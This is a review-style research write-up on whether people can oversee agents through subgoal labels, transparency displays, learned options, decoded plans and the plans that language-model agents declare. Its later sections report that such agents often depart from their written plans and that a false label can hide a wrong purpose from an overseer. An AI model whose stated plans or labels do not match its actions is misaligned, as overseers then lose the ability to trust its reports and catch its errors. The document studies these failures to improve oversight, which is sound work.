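| Missing step | Never starting the soup | Not directly, because the label describes only the current action |

When the subgoal is right but the execution is faulty, the label may even reassure people. Someone who checks that soup is the right meal may not go on to check the broth. A false label is worse, because it hides the one error a true label would have exposed, a wrong purpose, and makes the advice look correct. This couldn't easily happen in the restaurant game, where a program took the meal's name from the plan itself. A language-model agent's own account of a step has no such safeguard.

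A true label can also make good advice look bad. The best plan may be to start boiling the pasta water before the salad is finished, even though the salad is due first. A player who considers only the due times will then see the label "for the pasta" and think the advice is wrong. Das and colleagues mention orderings like this as one reason bad suggestions are hard to identify in the game. Players still followed most good advice, so the problem was probably small in this kitchen. It could be larger in a factory or a hospital, where many jobs overlap.

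Finally, a named subgoal is only useful to someone who has something to compare it with. The players could compare it with the due times in front of them. An overseer who doesn't know what should come next can understand the subgoal and still have no grounds for rejecting the advice.

### People supervising unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have studied a similar problem under the name "agent transparency". *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a model they often use, which has three levels of information. Level 1 covers the agent's current goals, actions and plans, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that outcome is. A subgoal label belongs mostly to level 1, though it also gives part of the reason for an action, which belongs to level 2.

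In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students defended a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a top plan and a second choice. Every student completed eight missions with the basic plan information, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with its projections and uncertainty also added. In each set of eight, the agent was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or intelligence reports.

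The students did best with all three levels, more often accepting the agent's recommendation when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Their workload and response times did not increase. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar experiment that separated uncertainty from the other projections. Chen and colleagues report that performance was again best with the most information and workload did not increase, but this time people took longer to respond.

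These experiments support showing reasons and projected outcomes, but they can't show whether the plan helped, because every participant saw it. They also suggest that a plan alone leaves out useful information. If an agent errs because it lacks a fact, its plan may still look sensible, and only its reasoning shows which facts it considered. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant. Unless the agent explains its reasoning, the operator may not realise that the plan is worse than it needs to be.

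More information can also do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour. The researchers checked for complacency, which here meant accepting wrong recommendations.

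In the first experiment, people knew about conditions on their current route but not on the alternative. When the agent gave its reason, people were less complacent and chose routes better. When it also gave the age of its information, their performance fell back to roughly what it was with no reason, perhaps because they weren't sure what to make of an hour-old report. The two groups that performed worse also reported more trust in the agent. In a second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency overall. People who had described themselves as less prone to complacency coped better with the extra information.

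The most recent systematic review that turned up, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), covers 17 experiments and finds a generally beneficial but uneven effect. Its results differ by what people had to do:

| Task | Experiments | Accuracy or performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to an agent's proposals | 6 | Three found more correct acceptances and rejections, one found no effect | No change in any that measured it |
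| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better, with exceptions | Usually lower or unchanged, higher in one |
| Monitor only | 6 | Too little evidence | Mixed |

The two base-defence experiments are probably among the three successes in the first row, so the review offers less independent support than it seems to. Twelve of the 17 studies recruited people with no expertise in the job, as Das and colleagues did.

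In one of the exceptions, licensed nuclear operators monitored automation that was carrying out a plant's start-up sequence. Some had separate displays showing what the agent was doing, including which part of the sequence it was on, much like the list of steps people might want from any agent. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the displays did not help the operators reach the task's goals, and the operators became worse at detecting abnormal conditions in the plant. The reviewers suggest that the operators may not have had enough capacity to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

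A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence on a mostly reliable aid can by itself raise overall accuracy, so the large average benefit is only weak evidence that transparency helps people reject bad advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually helps people accept and reject advice correctly, but that one earlier study found the opposite because transparency biased people towards agreeing.

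Whether extra information helps also depends on what it is. In a ship-steering task, Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence beside each recommendation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found that showing confidence did not help in a vehicle-management task.

### When the plan leaves a goal out

People can't tell from a label on the current action whether the plan could have achieved a goal it leaves out. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested explanations designed for this problem. A person can ask why a plan doesn't achieve some goal, and the tool lists the goals they would have to give up to achieve it. If they wouldn't have to give up any, the tool shows that the goal can be added.

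The tool bases its answers on minimal conflicts. A set of goals is a minimal conflict if no plan within the budget achieves all of them, but dropping any one makes the rest achievable. For example, a parent may be unable to take a friend to the sports centre, a child to music school and grandma to the supermarket in one afternoon, but able to manage any two of the three. A program finds all such conflicts in advance. When someone asks for one goal in a conflict and the current plan already achieves the others, the tool lists those others, at least one of which would have to be dropped.

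Eifler and colleagues tested this on three problems, with 100 people per problem, many of whom took part in more than one. In each round, people chose which goals to enforce and received a plan that met them. Half the people could then ask questions before they chose again. Each goal had a point value, and people earned a bonus for a high total.

In the family-afternoon problem, people who could ask questions found significantly better combinations of goals throughout the half-hour. In a parcel-delivery problem, their advantage became significant after about 15 minutes. A Mars rover problem had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 for the family afternoon. There, people who could ask questions started faster, but the others caught up, and the final difference was not significant (p = 0.88 for the average). Yet people rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three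 problems.

The positive results probably overstate the benefit somewhat. Eifler and colleagues excluded people in the question group who never asked a question, and about a quarter of the first-time users dropped out of the analysis. They had no equivalent way to remove less engaged people from the other group. In a smaller, earlier version of the study, *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, people who asked more questions tended to do better, with correlations of about 0.3, but none was statistically significant.

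The planner in these studies never gave false information, and nobody had to catch it making a mistake. The studies therefore support explaining conflicts to people who are choosing what a plan should achieve, but they don't test whether this helps people reject bad advice. Comments in the earlier version also suggest that people want information that neither labels nor conflicts provide. The most common request from people without the explanations, made by 13 of them, was for clearer rules about what was possible, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

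## Do the skills an agent learns match anything a person would recognise?

The skills an agent learns sometimes match ones a person would recognise, although almost the only people who have judged this are the researchers who trained the agents. In the restaurant game, Das and colleagues chose the meals as subgoals in advance, so the labels made sense to players. An agent that learns its own skills from reward may divide a task where no person would, and the usual training methods don't discourage this.

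### How an agent learns options from reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a widely used method for learning options without subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options, and any option can start in any state. Training adjusts each option's policy and termination condition, along with the higher-level policy that picks the next option. Most earlier methods first looked for useful states to serve as subgoals and then trained a policy to reach each one.

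A part of the program called the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect. Q(s, o) is its estimate if the agent carries on with option o in state s, and V(s) is its estimate if the agent chooses afresh among the options there. The difference is the option's advantage:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Training makes an option more likely to end in states where its advantage is negative, because the agent would do better to choose again there, and more likely to continue where the advantage is positive. It also adjusts the actions within each option to favour those that bring more reward in the task as a whole.

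These updates depend only on reward, so an option that ends at a doorway is no better than one that ends two steps past it if the agent collects the same reward either way. The definition of an option doesn't guarantee recognisable behaviour either. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) points out that a single option can contain several unrelated behaviours, because its policy may do different things in different parts of the map. To avoid this, the paper studies only "point options", which start in exactly one state and end in exactly one state.

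Agents can still learn skills that a person would recognise. When Bacon and colleagues trained agents with four or eight options in a grid of four rooms, the options were more likely to end near the doorways, where a person might also place a subgoal. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the up button and the other for those that included the down button. Bacon and colleagues called this solution easy to interpret, but they don't report testing whether other people found it so.

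### Two ways for options to collapse

An agent can solve any task of this kind with single actions, so it doesn't need options to get the most reward. The formula for the advantage also favours short options. If the agent always picks the option with the highest estimated value, V(s) equals that option's value, so the advantage is zero for that option and negative for the others. Training can then raise the probability that an option ends but never lower it. Options may eventually end after almost every step, and a display of the current option would then be little more useful than a list of actions.

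Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, countered this with a deliberation cost, a small penalty η each time an option ends. Training then uses A + η instead of the advantage A, so an option becomes more likely to end only when choosing again is better by more than η. Suppose the current option is worth 0.80 and choosing again is worth 0.81. The advantage is −0.01, so without the penalty the option becomes more likely to end. With η = 0.02, the sum is +0.01 and the option becomes more likely to continue.

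The penalty represents the computation needed to choose an option, which a long option spreads over many steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, and γ is the discount factor that makes later penalties count for less, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. An option that always ends after one step has a penalty of η per step. With κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the average penalty is about a ninth of that.

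Harb and colleagues tried this in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of paths. Without the penalty for switching options, the options soon ended at every step. With the penalty, they lasted for long stretches and ended at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. This looks like a sensible way to divide the game, but again the researchers judged it themselves, from a picture of the agent's track coloured by option.

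The designer also has to set the cost by hand, and its effect depends on the size of the rewards. In one version of the method, the score in the game Hero was 2,625 with no cost, 20,100 with a cost of η = 0.02, and 13,490 with η = 0.03.

In the opposite collapse, a single option runs for the whole episode. Klissarov and colleagues describe both collapses in their 2025 survey and call a more general solution an open problem. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) compared several costs in the four-room grid. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

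| Cost for ending an option | Steps per episode | Steps per option | Switches to a different option per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Falls as the option lasts longer | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Depends on how much better the current option is than the next best | 19.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The options in the third row are the longest, but the agent takes more than twice as many steps to reach the goal as it does with no cost. Someone watching would see a label that rarely changed while the agent took a very roundabout route. The most efficient agent, in the last row, has options that last only three steps on average. Ammoura and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the options have distinct meanings.

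An agent can also stay with a bad option because of early bad luck. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) gives an example with a good option that gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and a bad one that always gives 1/4. Each option has two actions, and the agent first tries each action once. If both trials of the good option give nothing, which happens one time in 16, the agent estimates its value at 0 and the bad option's at 1/4. Every episode begins with the bad option, which is still running when the agent reaches the choice, so the agent continues with it and never tries the good one again. An overseer who sees the same option running every time can't tell from the display whether the agent has found the best option or has just stopped trying the others.

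### Who found the options readable?

Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, gave simulated robots two options each. One robot, a hopper, had to get past slippery blocks by jumping over them or sliding across the top. It used one option to hop when no block was near and both to get over a block. Only the agents with options learned to get past the block and keep going.

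The researchers call the interpretability of these options "obvious", but this is their own judgement. They published videos but report no test with other people. A viewer would probably agree about the hopping option. The other one is harder to name, since "cross the ice" describes something the two options do together. In the standard movement tasks, the agent used one option only at the start, to build up speed, so a viewer shown the current option would have learned almost nothing from it for the rest of the episode.

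In *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning*, Young and Sutton (2023) found readable options in one environment and unreadable ones in another. In their method, option iteration, the agent simulates many possible futures before each move. The method then trains a set of options so that, from each state the agent visits, at least one matches the choices favoured by those simulations for the next several steps. The better options improve later simulations.

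The readable options came from a game called Compass, in which the agent starts somewhere on a 15-by-15 grid. One edge of the grid gives a reward and the other three give a penalty, and the agent can find the rewarding edge only by simulating. It learned four options that almost perfectly matched "go up", "go down", "go left" and "go right". Young and Sutton didn't ask anyone else to name the options, but most people would find it easy.

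In the other environment, the agent had to get through a 5-by-5 maze, which it controlled by moving around a separate 8-by-8 grid with a button in the middle of each edge. Every eighth step, the last button it had reached set its next move in the maze. Young and Sutton plotted the five learned options in several situations and found them hard to interpret, apart from one that tended to move upwards. A person might expect skills such as "press the up button".

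They also tested whether each option corresponded to a particular button. They ran every option 1,000 times from each of 1,000 random starting states and recorded the first button it reached. Across all starting states, the uncertainty about the button (its entropy) was 1.31, and knowing the option reduced it by only 0.19, or about 15%. Within a single starting state, the uncertainty averaged 0.87, and knowing the option reduced it by 0.36, or about 41%. The options therefore differed, but what each one did depended heavily on the starting state, so a fixed name such as "press up" would often have been wrong. The agent still performed much better with these options than with a single policy, which suggests that skills can be useful to an agent even when people can't interpret them.

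None of these papers reports asking an outsider to interpret the options. Researchers know how they built the agent and have usually watched it for a long time, so they may see a pattern that a newcomer would miss. They could easily run a fairer test by showing people clips of each option and asking them to choose a name, much as Verma and colleagues did with written descriptions of the Zelda agent's capabilities. Those descriptions had an advantage, though, because the program wrote them in a vocabulary that people already understood. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have labelled learned skills in words and then tested whether the labels stayed accurate in new situations.

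### Why hierarchy helps an agent learn

Agents with skills often learn hard tasks that other agents can't, but this doesn't prove that the skills reflect the real structure of the task. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied why such agents do better, using a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze or push blocks. In their best hierarchical agent, a higher-level policy chose a new target position every ten steps and a lower-level policy moved the joints to reach it. Ordinary agents, which chose joint movements directly, made almost no progress.

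Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent learned from a mixture of its own experience (70%) and the hierarchical agent's (30%), but it chose joint movements directly. With rewards added up over three steps at a time, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks and slightly worse in the maze. It should have done much worse if the main benefit came from learning in terms of target positions. The hierarchical agent's main advantage was therefore that it explored better and so collected more useful experience.

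To check this, the researchers built two agents that had no hierarchy but explored in a similar way to the hierarchical agent. One switched at random between a policy trained to earn reward and a policy trained to reach random positions. The other switched at random among five policies, all trained to earn the same reward. Each matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks.

The agent with five policies shows that dividing behaviour into parts can help an agent even when the parts mean nothing to a person. Switching between policies helped because it made exploration more varied, not because each policy had its own part of the task. During training, a screen could truthfully show "policy 3 is in control", and the overseer would learn nothing from it about what the agent was trying to do.

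A hierarchy can still explain an agent's behaviour. The hierarchical agent's target positions did direct the robot, so an overseer could have learned something from seeing them. But they were readable because the researchers had defined them as positions on a map, and an overseer could not have inferred this from the agent's success alone. Nachum and colleagues also found that exploring in terms of positions helped the agent learn, so meaningful subgoals had some value in training. Their conclusions cover only a few designs and four tasks, and they didn't test whether skills help when an agent moves on to a new task.

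### Many decompositions fit the same behaviour

Even a readable decomposition may be only one of several that fit the agent's behaviour. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) describes this problem for a program that looks for options in recorded behaviour. One option may reproduce the first few actions of a recording, while another reproduces a longer stretch that starts one step later. Because they overlap, the program can't use both in full. It chooses the division that makes the recorded actions most probable, but a different criterion could produce different pieces.

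A sensible criterion can also put a boundary where people wouldn't. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) proposes a criterion that favours options that let an agent solve several tasks with few decisions. In its example, the agent starts in the left-hand room and all four tasks continue in the right-hand room. An option that ends just past the doorway scores better than one that ends at the doorway, where most people would probably end the first stage. Stopping at the doorway means every task needs one more step to the right, which counts as an extra decision.

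In an invented example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a square room, with a key in the bottom-right corner and a locked door in the top-right corner. The agent can move diagonally, but in all 20 recorded episodes it goes right along the bottom and then up to the door. One observer describes this as "fetch the key, then open the door", and another as "go right to the wall, then up". Both descriptions fit all 20 episodes, and more episodes in the same room wouldn't help to choose between these decompositions because both predict the same moves.

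The table adds three new situations and a third description, "get through the door by the shortest possible route", which has no subgoals.

| Invented situation | Fetch the key, then open the door | Go right to the wall, then up | Get through the door by the shortest possible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in its usual corner | Right, then up | Right, then up | Right, then up |
| Key moved to the top-left corner | Up, then right | Right, then up | Up, then right |
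| Agent already has the key | Diagonally to the door | Right, then up | Diagonally to the door |
| Door unlocked, key in its usual corner | Right, then up | Right, then up | Diagonally to the door |

A good first step is to test the descriptions in new situations where their predictions disagree. When someone moves the key to the top-left corner, the agent goes up and then right. This rules out "go right to the wall, then up", even though that description had been correct every time before.

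Another test is to intervene on the supposed subgoal. If the agent goes to the corner to get the key, it should skip the corner when it already has one. When someone gives it the key at the start, it does go diagonally to the door, which supports the description "fetch the key". Researchers can sometimes also intervene inside the agent, by changing the part of its network that seems to represent the subgoal.

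"Fetch the key, then open the door" has passed both tests, but so has the description with no subgoals. Comparing a decomposition with a plausible alternative requires a case where the two lead to different predictions, such as one where the door is unlocked. In this example, the agent then ignores the key and goes diagonally to the door. It had fetched the key before only because the door was locked, so an overseer who expected it to fetch the key every time would be wrong.

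Tests can't rule out every rival description of a skill, so it makes sense to concentrate on those that would lead the overseer to act differently. If every door in the building is always locked, "fetch the key, then open the door" is good enough, because the agent will never meet an unlocked one.

### Finding a plan inside a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies tests of this kind to a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned the game from reward, without built-in options or a built-in planning procedure.

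The researchers guessed that the network might track two things for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. To check, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict both from the network's internal activity. These probes were far more accurate than similar ones given only the board, so they were reading something the network had already computed. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

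A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also intervened. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's activity to represent "never" on squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size to the network's activity.

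| Layer of the network | Agent takes the long route | Random change | Agent pushes the box along the long route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a researcher's impression of a coloured track. The arrows describe future behaviour, and changing what they represent usually changes the behaviour to match. The results for random changes varied widely between sets, but the targeted changes still had a clear advantage, especially in the third layer.

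The decoded plans are easy to read partly because the researchers chose what to look for. Sokoban is played on a small grid, and the network's internal layout matches it square by square, so arrows were a natural thing to look for. It's harder to know what to look for in an agent that writes software or runs a warehouse. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

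An overseer would also have to treat the arrows as provisional, because the plans often had flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route, and the network kept revising them. In some levels it first planned an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate, so a plan read at the start may not be the one the agent carries out.

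## Do language-model agents do what their plans say?

Language-model agents often don't follow their plans unless the software around the model makes them. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then act freely. On three of four benchmarks, most runs departed from the plan, and agents almost never followed long plans completely. Bush and colleagues had to decode the Sokoban agent's plan from its network. A language-model agent's plan is easier to read because it is in ordinary words, but it may have little to do with what the agent does next. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, though, and actions that match a plan weren't necessarily influenced by it.

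### Four questions about one plan

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program that calculates the wrong average when a list has missing values. The agent writes a four-step plan: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and rerun the test to check the fix.

| Measure | Question | In the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | Is the plan suitable for the task? | Yes, since it finds the bug before fixing it and checks the result |
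| Plan adherence | How much of the plan did the agent complete? | Half, if it finds and changes the code but never writes or runs a test |
| Plan-order faithfulness | Did it carry out the steps in the stated order? | No, if it changes the code before it writes the test |
| Causal faithfulness | Did the written steps influence what it did? | Delete or change the second step and see whether it still writes the test |

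An agent's actions can match its plan without depending on it. The agent may complete all four steps in order because it learned that routine in training and would have followed it without any plan. The plan then predicts the agent's behaviour correctly, but if an overseer crosses out the second step, writing the test, the agent will still do it.

### Plans that nothing enforces

Oota and colleagues compared three ways of running an agent on household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Verified). In the first, the agent had no plan and repeatedly reasoned, took one action and looked at the result, a simple loop known as ReAct. In the second, the model wrote a plan and the agent received it as text in the same loop, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. In the third, a program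 passed the plan to an executor that controlled the order of the steps.

A rule-based program checked whether agents followed the unenforced plans. It discarded any text that didn't describe an action, then matched each remaining step to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step had a match and the matches came in the stated order. The agent could take extra actions in between, so one that planned to take a mug from the countertop could look at two countertops first.

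| Runs that kept the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4% | 44.6% | 25.4% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 23.7% | 36.1% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-4 | 21.5% | 28.2% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of 22–45% across three benchmarks. This is the range of the entries for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench with Gemma-4's 12.1% left out. With that entry included, the range is 12–45% and the unweighted average of the nine entries is about 27%. The abstract's figure also excludes WebArena, where every model kept its plan more often than on the other three benchmarks. Oota and colleagues attribute this to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table lists averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps. The text and the table also give different figures for how often agents kept their WebArena plans, so those results are best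 treated as uncertain.

Longer plans survived less often:

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4, Mind2Web | Gemma-4, ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 73.3% | 91.7% | 33.4% |
| 4–5 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 25.6% |
| 6–7 | 31.2% | 4.8% | 15.5% |
| 8–10 | 10.0% | 0% | 21.2% |
| More than 10 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

It isn't always clear whether an agent followed a plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71% of them, with a κ of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (κ of 0.31 and 0.34). The percentages are therefore rough, though the gap between short and long plans is too large to come from scoring errors alone.

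The check may also be too strict for some plans. The model had to choose one of four plan types, and the type called "sequential" lets an agent revise the remaining steps after each result. Most of DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans were sequential, so some runs that failed the check may have included only changes that the plan type allowed.

### Why long plans rarely survive whole

Agents complete long plans as written less often partly because each step is another chance to deviate. If an agent follows each step with probability 0.85, independently of the others, it follows all n steps with probability 0.85ⁿ, which is 44% for five steps and 20% for ten.

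The steps in a real plan aren't independent. An agent that never finds the faulty code, for example, can't fix it. When missed steps cluster like this, the agent follows more plans in full than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, an agent follows 85% of its plans in full and abandons the rest at the start, so it completes 85% of its steps on average and 85% of its ten-step plans. If the missed steps are instead spread evenly, so that every ten-step plan misses one or two, it completes none of those plans.

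The formula can also overestimate how many plans an agent keeps. Gemma-4 kept 49.6% of its four- and five-step plans on ALFWorld, which corresponds to keeping each step with a probability of about 0.86. At that rate, it should have kept about 36% of its plans with six or seven steps, but it kept only 4.8%. One likely reason is that its longer plans were also of a different type. Its sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps, and it kept 49.4% of them. Its "hierarchical" plans, which divide the task into subgoals and each subgoal into smaller steps, averaged 10 steps, and it kept 0.8% of them. Longer plans probably go with harder tasks too, so we can't tell from this study how much of the decline comes from length alone.

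### Making the agent follow the plan

Each type of plan had its own executor. The predefined executor followed a list of steps without revising it. The sequential one revised the remaining steps after each result, and the hierarchical one gave each subgoal to a separate worker. The search executor wrote up to four alternative plans, ran each from a fresh start, and had a judge model pick the run that looked best.

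On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 48% of tasks when nothing enforced the plan and in 92% when an executor did. On SWE-bench, the rates were 36% and 44%. The higher figures are for the executor that turned out best on each benchmark, which was search on ALFWorld and hierarchical on SWE-bench. When the model chose the type of plan itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench.

Because search gets several tries, Oota and colleagues also ran the agent without a plan three times and let the same judge pick one of the runs. This table gives the success rates on ALFWorld.

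| Method | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, one run | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| Unenforced plan, one run | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| No plan, three runs, judge picks one | 52.6% | 66.4% |
| No plan, three runs, at least one succeeds | 60.0% | 75.8% |
| Predefined executor | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| Search executor | 91.8% | 79.6% |

With DeepSeek-V4, search scored 48 points higher than one run without a plan, and extra attempts account for about 9 of those points. With Qwen3.6, they account for about half of the gain (13 of 26 points), and a judge that always picked a successful run would have closed most of the remaining gap. Nobody ran the unenforced plan three times, so the comparison is imperfect. It also can't separate the benefit of enforcing a plan from the benefit of trying several different plans. The predefined executor, which follows its plan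 most literally, was only slightly better than leaving the plan unenforced. Search also requires being able to start again, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but impossible once an agent has sent an email.

The hierarchical executor follows only one plan, so the SWE-bench gain didn't come from running several candidates. But DeepSeek-V4 solved 38.4% of those tasks without a plan, so the gain over no plan is about 6 points rather than 8. Having the judge pick one of three runs without a plan raised that score to 41.0%. The hierarchical executor also generally calls the model more often than a single plain run.

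An agent can leave a plan unfinished even when the plan is enforced. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.65 steps, and the agent completed about two of them. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks but still fixed 44.2% of the bugs, so nearly all of its successes came from runs with unfinished plans. An overseer can rely on the order of the steps in an enforced plan but shouldn't assume that the agent will reach the later ones.

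Plan quality is also a poor predictor of success. A judge model gave DeepSeek-V4's unenforced plans on ALFWorld 2.84 out of 3 and its search plans 2.53, but the search plans succeeded almost twice as often. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success never exceeded 0.181.

### Following a plan that someone else wrote

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied plans that developers give to an agent. An agent that departs from such a plan is not following an instruction, whereas one that departs from its own plan has given a wrong, or at least outdated, forecast of its behaviour. A plan the agent wrote may show an overseer what it intends to do, while a supplied plan shows only what the developer wants. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Oota and colleagues passed each plan from one model call to later ones, so the acting agent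 received even its "own" plan as text.

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model inspect and edit code, with four models. The standard plan had the same four phases as the coding example above: navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They measured compliance in three ways:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carries out at least once.
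- **Order compliance** is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by that number plus any other kinds of phase the agent adds.

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. In one example, the agent began reproducing the bug at step 1, navigating at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. Three of the four phases are in the planned order, so order compliance is 0.75, and the overall score is 0.91 if the other two scores are 1. Another agent navigated, patched and submitted its work without running any tests. It scores 0.5 for phases and 0.5 for order, so its overall score is 0.63 if it added nothing else. That is high for an agent that skipped half the plan, so these figures aren't comparable with Oota and colleagues'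 all-or-nothing percentages.

The researchers then varied the plan:

| Plan the agent received | Effect on bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer for every model, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Fewer for every model |
| Validation left out | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Running existing tests added | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
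| Summary of changes added | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, almost no change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for every model |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. The evidence from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small is convincing. Both reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted reproduction, as if the omission were a reason to skip it. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is much weaker, because when the plan omitted reproduction, 349 of its runs contained badly formed commands that led to repeated errors. Those errors probably explain its results more than the plan does.

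The runs without a plan also show why adherence to a plan can't establish that the plan caused the behaviour. Devstral-small mostly went through the standard phases even without the plan. If it had received the plan, an observer would have seen high compliance and might have credited the plan.

Reminders seem to work by keeping the agent on the task. They improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models, but all four fixed more bugs with reminders. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. On a harder set of bugs, average compliance across all the plans was 13% lower, though that comparison covers only 31 bugs. Both studies used small or older models, so the best current agents may follow plans more closely.

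### Adaptation or drift?

An agent that departs from its plan may be behaving sensibly. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems, where the report contained enough information to find it. It followed the plan more closely on hard problems, so its failed runs tended to follow the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

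Following the plan can also make an agent fail. With no plan, each of the four models fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. Only 4 to 16 of these per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between runs. In those cases, the agent had tried to reproduce the bug, as the plan required, but had written an incorrect test and then kept changing the code without ever passing it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug.

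Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how agents act when their earlier notes go out of date. The agents had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone, while background events switched the locks. Announcements told the agents which file's lock had switched, but not its new state. The researchers took moments when the agent's notes correctly recorded a file as unlocked, then continued the same history with and without an announcement that the lock had changed. When the model Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when its earlier notes were removed. Fresh reasoning made it respond more to the change, but it still moved the file in 21 cases with its notes in place. The notes recorded facts rather than plans, but an outdated plan could plausibly mislead an agent in the same way.

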